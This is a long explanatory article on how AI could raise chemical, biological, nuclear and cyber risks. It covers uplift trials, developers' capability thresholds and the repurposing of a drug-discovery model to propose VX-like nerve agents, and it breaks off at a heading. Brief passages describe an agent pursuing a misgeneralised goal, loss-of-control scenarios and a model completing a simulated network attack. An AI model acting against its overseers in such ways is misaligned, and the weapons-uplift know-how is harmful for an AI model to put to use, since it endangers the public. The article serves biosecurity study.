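# How AI could amplify chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and why its use in military command may be hazardous

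## How AI can add to the risk from weapons

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can kill or injure very large numbers of people. Cyberattacks, which break into or disable computer systems, seldom kill directly, but they can shut down hospitals, power grids and other services that lives depend on. Artificial intelligence affects these risks mostly through language models, systems trained on text that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps, without a person choosing each one. Biological design tools are more specialised models, trained on biological data, that propose proteins, genes or whole genomes.

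AI can add to the danger in three ways. It can help an attacker learn, plan, write code or design a weapon. An AI agent can do damage nobody ordered while carrying out a task its operators thought harmless. And AI can distort the judgement of people who already command weapons, for example by giving an officer a false or overconfident assessment of the situation shortly before a decision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an official summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it belongs to a series that governments started after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The report concludes that AI systems can supply detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and it finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyber operations. It says it is still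 uncertain how much either has raised the overall risk. The report has no chapter on military command, though it covers the psychology of relying on machines. It came out in February 2026, and some of its findings on the limits of AI agents are already out of date.

### From intent to harm

To use a weapon of this kind, an attacker has to plan the attack, acquire what it needs, make the weapon and deliver it. Analysts divide this process into different steps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), an analysis of one biological design tool, lists seven, beginning with the intention to attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists six for biology. Under either scheme, failure at any required step is enough to stop the attack.

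AI adds to the risk from weapons to the extent that it makes some step in developing or using them easier. The usual term is uplift, which means how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available to them, usually the internet. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the book. To measure uplift, researchers give one group an AI system and another only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers avoid testing actual weapons work for legal and safety reasons, so they often use harmless stand-ins such as culturing low-risk bacteria. These trials therefore measure uplift in weapons work only indirectly.

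AI can help untrained people do what trained people already can (novice uplift) or help trained people do something new (expert uplift). There are far more novices than experts, but each novice needs much more help. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and are still limited by their lack of expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. State programmes may gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

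Much laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions do not fully convey. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore separates knowledge-based uplift, which shows in written plans and protocols, from what it calls real uplift, which shows at the bench. AI may supply some of this practical knowledge too. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols, a skill people normally learn by working in a laboratory. However, a test question supplies the relevant facts, which someone at a bench would first have to notice.

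### A calculation with assumed numbers

The way the steps combine explains much of the disagreement about AI and weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt needs three steps and that each has a 40% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

| Assumed case | Step A | Step B | Step C | Whole attempt |
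|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 40% | 40% | 40% | 6.4% |
| AI helps with one step | 60% | 40% | 40% | 9.6% |
| AI helps with all three | 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% |
| One step stays impossible | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Modest help with a single step raises the total by half, while the same help with every step more than triples it. But if any step stays at zero, the total is also zero, however good the help is with the other steps.

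A very difficult step can limit the overall chance of success almost as much as an impossible one. For example, an attempt might require three steps, with a 40% chance of success at each of the first two and a 1% chance at the last. If AI made the first two certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise from 0.16% to 1%. People could accurately call that a sixfold increase or point out that 99 attempts in 100 would still fail.

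Two people can agree that a model knows more virology than most virologists and still disagree about how dangerous it is. More knowledge changes little if knowledge was never the main obstacle, but the gains multiply if the model also helps with the hands-on steps, or soon will. Bengio and colleagues report both views among experts. Some think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures, while others think AI already makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Uplift trials have not settled the disagreement, because their results are mixed and the early ones soon became outdated as models improved. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists from several countries, issued a firmer warning in April 2026. According to the summary in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance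 2026* (2026), it warned that AI's growing ability at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

The theory of such chains gives some support to each side. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled biological risk in a world where a few actors have great resources and most have little. Under the model's assumptions, a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator of an attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous, and the hardest step is the main limit on any actor. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the likely source. The argument about ESM3 rests on this last result, because making several steps easier works much like shortening the chain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* estimates that access to the tool could ease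 four of the seven steps.

Anterola and colleagues accept that hard physical steps limit the overall risk at present, but they warn against relying on this too much. Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If either of two independent routes would do, and each works 40% of the time, the step succeeds 64% of the time, so a calculation that counts only one route understates the danger. Hard steps may also get easier, because laboratory automation and biological design tools can turn manual work into work that software can help with. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from physical barriers "a monitored, time-limited assumption". They also concede that none of the research they cite shows AI taking anyone through a weapons project from start to finish.

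Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from a success. AI could therefore increase expected harm by raising the number of attempts, even if each were no more likely to succeed. In a podcast from RAND (2026), a US research institute, the biologist Steph Guerra says AI might lower motivational, technical and operational barriers to acquiring biological weapons. She treats help in getting round biosecurity controls and the design of agents not found in nature as two further dangers.

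For biology, nobody can check any of these terms against experience, because sophisticated attacks have been too rare in modern times to give a success rate. Experts have to estimate the figure for each step instead. For cyberattacks, there are many incident reports, and evaluators can also run a whole attack on a simulated network and count how often it works. Later evidence can therefore correct a confident estimate for AI-assisted cybercrime if it is wrong, but there is no comparable way to test one for AI-assisted bioterrorism.

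### Capability thresholds

AI developers deal with this uncertainty partly by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. To define a threshold, a developer has to decide whose uplift counts and against what baseline, and a comparison by Anterola and colleagues shows that companies have decided differently. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic likewise separates people with basic technical backgrounds from expert-backed teams, while Google DeepMind has a single level for actors with low to medium resources.

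The choice of baseline matters because if developers compared each new model with whatever was already online, including last year's models, every release might show only a small gain while the total gain kept growing. A baseline with a fixed date avoids this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's threshold, which requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and criticizes the developer for never specifying how much uplift is material.

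Reaching a threshold is therefore less definite than it sounds. Anthropic has acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two levels. Several developers have added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a model would seriously help novices, which is weaker evidence than showing that it would. Developers' policies also cover different risks. OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattack, whereas Anthropic dropped that category from its policy in February 2026.

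### Damage nobody ordered

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against what its developers or users intend, and ordinary training can produce such a system. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to that location and collecting the coin had produced the same results during training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's success which of the two it had learned.

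Whether a mistake like this does serious damage depends largely on how important the connected systems are, what resources the agent can use, and what it is permitted to do. An agent that misreads its task on an isolated test machine wastes some computing time, but the same agent could delete records or shut down a service if it had passwords to a working network.

The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Agents have since improved at long tasks, at least in software. Anterola and colleagues report that in April an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview,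 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten tries, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed none. The testers had asked for the attack, so the result is evidence of ability rather than disobedience, and it does not show how likely the model would be to succeed against a real network. However, an attack carried out entirely on computers would not be slowed by the need for laboratory work.

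### People who already command weapons

States with nuclear weapons have already built the missiles, submarines and aircraft to deliver them, so they have completed most of the steps that would hold back another attacker. The remaining step is a decision to use the weapons. A mistaken decision could cause escalation, a move to a more violent or more dangerous level of conflict, and no lack of skill or materials would prevent it.

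Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people that leaders rely on to receive warnings, make decisions and send orders about nuclear weapons. Specialists often call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. It has to carry out a genuine order even during an attack, and it must never act on a mistaken or unauthorised one. These aims conflict. A faster response, for instance, leaves less time to check whether an alarm is false.

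AI can affect such decisions even if no one gives it the power to launch. A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a human formally decides. It might identify vehicles in satellite images or list possible responses to an attack, which influences the facts and options the decision-maker sees. A human is "in the loop" when a machine needs their approval to act, but they may have little time or independent information, and may not realistically be able to refuse.

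Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn approval into a formality. Bengio and colleagues note that people in aviation and similar work have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and have acted on its wrong advice. They also cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. People's own skills can also fade. In one study, clinicians' ability to find tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

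None of the people in these experiments were deciding whether to fire a weapon, and the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The experiments make the danger plausible in a command post, but they do not show how often it would occur there or that commanders would do better without software. People misread radar and satellite data on their own, and a system that compares more sources might catch an error that a tired officer would miss.

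Researchers have proposed remedies such as making people more accountable for their decisions and running drills to detect over-reliance. There is also evidence that slow, deliberate thinking counteracts the mental shortcuts behind automation bias. But a leader who has just heard that missiles are on the way has little time for this, because an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive.

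## The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, invited a small company to speak at a conference on scientific advances that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used AI to look for new medicines. Its researchers later admitted that they had hardly thought about how anyone might misuse their software. To prepare the talk, they tried to misuse it themselves. Fabio Urbina and colleagues described the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

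The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them using predictions learned from data on existing ones. It normally adds points for a useful predicted effect in the body and subtracts points for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they also steered the search towards substances resembling VX, a 20th-century nerve agent, without giving the program its exact structure. In under six hours on the company's own server, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' cut-off. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. Many of the unfamiliar molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX.

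Von Csefalvay (2022), in a sceptical reply titled *A different shade of grey*, still accepted that a program built to avoid toxicity can be made to seek it. He wrote that almost anyone who designs drugs by computer already knows this, and estimated that it would take a few hours' work and about $100 of rented computing. The danger is hard to remove from the software because a program that could not predict toxicity would also be worse at designing safe medicines.

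The experiment did not show that any of the new molecules would work as a weapon, since nobody made or tested them and the researchers did not check whether anyone could. The toxicity figures were extrapolations. The program had learned about toxicity mainly from pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and the researchers' own analysis placed the new molecules well apart from these. Predictions tend to be less reliable for cases unlike the training data. Picking the highest scores from a very large number of candidates makes this worse, because it favours molecules whose toxicity the program has overestimated. Finding VX shows that the search could reach a real weapon, but the researchers had pointed it in that direction, so the result is weak evidence of the accuracy of the other predictions. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* answered "Well, maybe" to the suggestion that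 the program had become a generator of likely deadly molecules.

### From a design to a weapon

Von Csefalvay's main objection was that nobody needs a new nerve agent. Existing ones are lethal enough, and current antidotes would work just as well against a new one that acted on the body in the same way. An attacker can skip the design step by choosing a known weapon, so making that step easier does little to improve the chance of a successful attack.

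An attacker might still want a new agent because it could escape routine monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but much of the routine monitoring under it depends on lists of particular substances. Von Csefalvay accepted that an agent outside these controls would interest an attacker, but he thought the models of the time offered no help with avoiding them. Experts advising the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, have since taken the possibility more seriously. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they estimate that thousands of chemical relatives of known agents might be similarly lethal yet fall outside present controls.

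An attacker would still have to make whichever substance they chose. A computer can propose a molecule that no one knows how to produce, or that is too difficult to produce in useful amounts. Von Csefalvay points out that some promising medicines never reach patients because no one finds an affordable way to manufacture them on a large scale. Yet drug companies have legal suppliers, proper equipment and staff who can openly ask for advice.

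The attacker would also need precursors, the chemicals from which the agent is made. Governments control trade in some of these, and an unusual order may attract attention. Scaling up from a small sample is a separate problem, and it increases the danger to the people doing the work. The OPCW's experts say that chemists have traditionally needed much tacit knowledge to fix failed reactions and scale up successful ones. They think AI can now help with planning, which lowers one technical barrier, but an attacker would still need materials and equipment.

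A finished agent then has to remain effective in storage and transport and reach many people in a harmful dose. A toxicity score doesn't measure any of this. Von Csefalvay notes that weapons designers may even prefer a less toxic substance if it is easier to produce and handle, so ranking molecules by toxicity alone does not rank them by their value as weapons.

### How far Aum Shinrikyo got

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known test of what a private group can do. It began as a yoga school and became an apocalyptic cult. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, it had "considerable wealth and scientific expertise", and unlike most people who might ask a chatbot about weapons, its members spent years working on them.

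In June 1994 the group released a nerve agent from a truck in the city of Matsumoto. The target was a dormitory housing three judges who were hearing a lawsuit (Olson, 1999, *Aum Shinrikyo*). According to *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data*, the cloud affected about 600 people and killed seven of them. On 20 March 1995 members released the same agent on five trains in the Tokyo subway during the morning rush. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) gives a toll of 12 dead, 54 severely injured and 980 moderately affected, while more than 5,000 people sought help. The dead and severely injured were about one in a hundred of those who sought help. By other counts, the two attacks killed 20 people in total.

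These attacks were terrible, but they fell far short of the mass killing that the sect wanted. They required money, premises, trained people and a long period in which the authorities failed to stop the sect. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the weapons programmes with the help of former insiders for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary of the study's first edition, reports that the Japanese police were "remarkably lax", but that even their occasional actions made the group shelve its weapons work several times. Senior members also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the leader, Shoko Asahara.

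AI might have answered some of the group's technical questions, but it would have been less help with police raids or with managers who told their leader what he wanted to hear.

Aum did much worse with biology. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts by Aum to spread biological agents in a city. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas an appropriately trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. This seems to conflict with the OPCW experts' emphasis on tacit knowledge in chemistry. Both views can be right if training supplies that knowledge, in which case written help from an AI system would be more useful to a chemist than to a beginner. It might also be more useful in chemistry than in biology, where the role of tacit knowledge is more disputed.

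It is hard to generalise from one group. Aum also bought its equipment and materials on the open market before the Convention took effect in 1997. A similar group today might have more trouble buying them, but would possibly find information much easier to get.

### Laboratories that work by remote control

The OPCW began looking closely at AI well after the 2022 experiment. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024. Its expert working group started in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's report, published in March 2026, cites the experiment as evidence that AI can reduce the expertise someone needs to search for highly toxic substances, but it focuses more on what might happen after the search.

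A cloud laboratory uses robots to carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment based on the results of the last one. The working group cites RAND researchers, who counted 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories in 2025. In principle, someone could use planning software and a cloud laboratory to have a complex molecule made without touching any chemicals.

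Authorities have often monitored for misuse by looking for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but the customer of a remote laboratory may buy neither. However, the company running the laboratory can check who the customer is, examine the request and refuse it. According to one review cited by the working group, the safety and security concerns are manageable if providers take precautions and people remain clearly accountable. Remote laboratories could therefore make misuse easier or harder, depending on how carefully providers screen their customers. The group found that some sellers of AI planning tools ask users for little or no identification.

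The experts recommend that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of these sellers and develop a list of warning signs for national authorities. They also want it to use AI in its inspections. About 90 states send it declarations of their chemical activities, which run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff enter this material manually. Software could extract the data and flag cases where one country's reported exports of a controlled chemical do not match another's reported imports, with people checking the results.

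Another recommendation is to use AI to map dangerous substances related to known chemical weapons, so that inspectors can prepare to detect them. This is much the same kind of search that Urbina and colleagues carried out, but for defence. The results would need protection, since a good map would also help an attacker.

### What it means to reach a threshold

MegaSyn could only propose molecules, whereas a general language model can explain a procedure, suggest why it failed and help plan the next attempt, so it could in theory assist with several steps. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, covers help with novel ones.

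No single test determines whether a model has reached either level. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) combined knowledge questions, longer tasks, trials of how much the model helped people plan, and sessions in which experts tried to draw out dangerous assistance. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out serious uplift and released the model with stronger safeguards.

When developers say they acted "as a precaution", they mean that they added safeguards without knowing whether they were needed, because unnecessary safeguards cause some inconvenience, while missing ones could contribute to many deaths.

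The tests behind that 2025 decision focused on biology, so a shared label for chemical and biological weapons can suggest more evidence about chemistry than there is. Success in a virology test is weak evidence that a model could help a chemist, and there are few independent tests of recent language models on chemical-weapons tasks.

The tests also became less informative as models improved, because once a model gets nearly everything right, its score no longer shows the extent of its ability. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and that many of the concrete tests could no longer measure its full ability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi had already argued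 that Anthropic was right to release that earlier model but that its process for making such judgements was breaking down.

The wording of the higher threshold, CB-2, has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once described assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised definition requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could give a capable team a great deal of help without being able to replace such specialists, and so fall below the new threshold.

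Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and described the second judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When Anthropic was in doubt about the lower threshold in 2025, it assumed the worse case, but it judged on balance that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one.

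Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's strongest existing model. Relying on this comparison is reasonable if the earlier assessment of that model was sound, but any error in it would carry over to the new model.

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 in July 2026, and reached the same result for Claude Opus 5.5 in its September system card. No outside confirmation of the Opus 5.5 result had emerged by early October. To check it properly, independent testers would need access to the model without its safeguards and the detailed results behind Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic could not safely publish all of those results, because a full record of successful answers might help someone build a weapon.

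## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

By early 2025 language models were outscoring biologists on written tests, but nobody knew how much they would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran an experiment that summer to find out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

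The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and got new ones as the companies released them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so that refusals would be less likely to hide what the models could do. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, and neither group could ask other people for help.

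Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA.

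All participants received safety training and a four-hour course in using AI, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to find a procedure, work out what the equipment did and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### What the participants managed

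Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had chosen this comparison in advance as their main result, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

| Task | Internet plus AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
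| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The P value was 0.059, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P value fell to 0.025.

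That second figure needs some caution because leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike than random assignment made them. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one result would look significant by chance, and they used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI and so reaches significance more easily. However, the AI group also completed the cell task about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts, so it is reasonable to think that AI gave some real help on that task.

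After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, which used evidence from each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at least a little was about 85%. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

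Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step in 21 cases. (Active Site's plain-language summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16.) This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage can be counted many times. It does suggest that AI helped people get started, even if it seldom got them to the end.

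### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If one of the five successes in the internet group had happened in the AI group instead, the AI group would have had more successes. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

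The researchers had expected many more successes. When they planned the trial, they assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, in which case about 75 people in each group would have been enough. In a companion study, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

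The trial cannot rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, but it is fairly strong evidence against the much larger effect that many people expected. The forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, reports in an essay for METR, which tests AI models, that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. He also values the trial for showing how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

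Even if the success rate doubled from 6.6% to 13%, seven in eight novices would still not finish within eight weeks. The trial cannot show how many people would try or how much harm a success would do.

It is also hard to know how closely the trial resembles a real attempt. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes asking what the designers of any AI safety test measured and which claims the measurement supports. Active Site measured whether beginners could do separate, harmless tasks in a laboratory that was already built and stocked. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and connect the steps into one project, none of which Hong and colleagues included. But an attacker might have helpers, better models, and years instead of weeks. Righetti says it is still unknown whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real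 world.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, partly funded the trial. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the researchers say that funders only advised on the design and had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main outcome before the work began, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

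AI appeared to help more in an earlier study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, but the study had only ten participants, all employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model. Over three days, they tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

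With groups this small, the gap could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are harder to use because the paper's figures for the internet group don't add up. The paper reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives the total as three. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

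The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. In early sessions, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve this, but some participants found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

The Los Alamos team concluded that future studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argued that researchers would learn more by recording exactly where and how AI helps, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. Righetti wants more large trials. The two approaches can be combined, and Active Site's trial became much more informative once other researchers read what its participants had typed.

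### Much larger gains on a computer

People expected so much from the trial partly because of the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 had outscored 94% of specialists. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the test, which has 322 questions about failed experiments. In the version experts took, they had to pick out every true statement from a list. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

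In the same month as the Active Site results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* how novices did on such questions with AI. "In silico" means that the work was done entirely on computers. Participants attempted eight sets of problems and had up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the tests, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. Novices with AI averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

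These participants used models with their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as peaceful purposes.

The 4.16 multiplier is less impressive beside the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, though the ratio of these rounded figures is closer to 3.4. A low starting score leaves room for a large multiple. Novices in the Active Site trial grew cells successfully 55% of the time without AI, so even perfect help could not have doubled their success rate. The 4.16 and 1.42 figures should therefore not be read as two measurements of the same thing.

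The comparison with experts is also limited because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices generally had ample time. Only ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests, although each answered many questions with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the longer programming tasks. Some participants in both groups had evaluated language models before, unlike a typical beginner.

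Even so, the effect is large enough that it would be hard to explain away. Zhang and colleagues show that AI can raise a beginner's written answers to expert level on some difficult tests, but they didn't ask anyone to follow those answers in a laboratory.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

A person using AI has to get the right answer from the model, recognise that it is right and then act on it. Testing a model directly shows only whether it can produce the answer.

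Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using models, so some of the benefit was lost before any laboratory work began. The same thing happened in a medical study of nearly 1,300 people by researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere (2026). People who asked chatbots about medical problems did no better than those who used other methods, although the models did very well on standard tests of medical knowledge.

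Hong and colleagues suggest that the wording of the tests, which experts write in technical language, is partly responsible. A beginner may not know the right term and is less able to see that an answer is wrong. An experienced biologist can ask a narrower question, reject bad advice and ask again. If so, a written test better indicates how much a model would help an expert than how much it would help a beginner.

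Participants may also have used the models badly. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded a picture, an obvious way to ask why a dish of cells looked wrong. Yet those who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that more use would not have helped, because struggling participants may have asked more questions.

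Some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the transcripts showed

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge the initial interpretation of the trial as good evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. The trial had seemed to show this because most of the novices failed at the bench despite having access to models with extensive knowledge. The three worked with researchers from SecureBio and RAND who went back through the AI conversations and the participants' laboratory notebooks.

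They looked closely at the DNA task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a language model. In the original analysis, of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, 56 asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so about four in five of those who had planned correctly seemed to have failed through lack of manual skill.

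But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed what they had actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Thirty-one of the 60 were therefore attempting something that could not have worked, however skilful they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. With the original figure of 56 instead of 29, the success rate at the bench would have been only 21%.

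Rodriguez and colleagues trace part of the failure to the models, which often gave wrong advice and answered poorly written questions badly. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, reporting that participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the right ones.

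The 41% probably overestimates how many people overall could have succeeded with a good plan. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, which might also have made them better at the bench. Even in this selected group, more than half failed. The count also covers only people with AI, and 18% of the internet group completed the DNA task without any advice from a model. Wrong advice helps explain why AI gave no advantage on this task, but not why the task was so hard for everyone.

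A better language model might not change much if the novices failed because they had clumsy hands, but each improvement in the models could remove some of the failures if they came from following bad plans. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor questions better, so a new trial could find a larger benefit.

### How much protection inexperience gives

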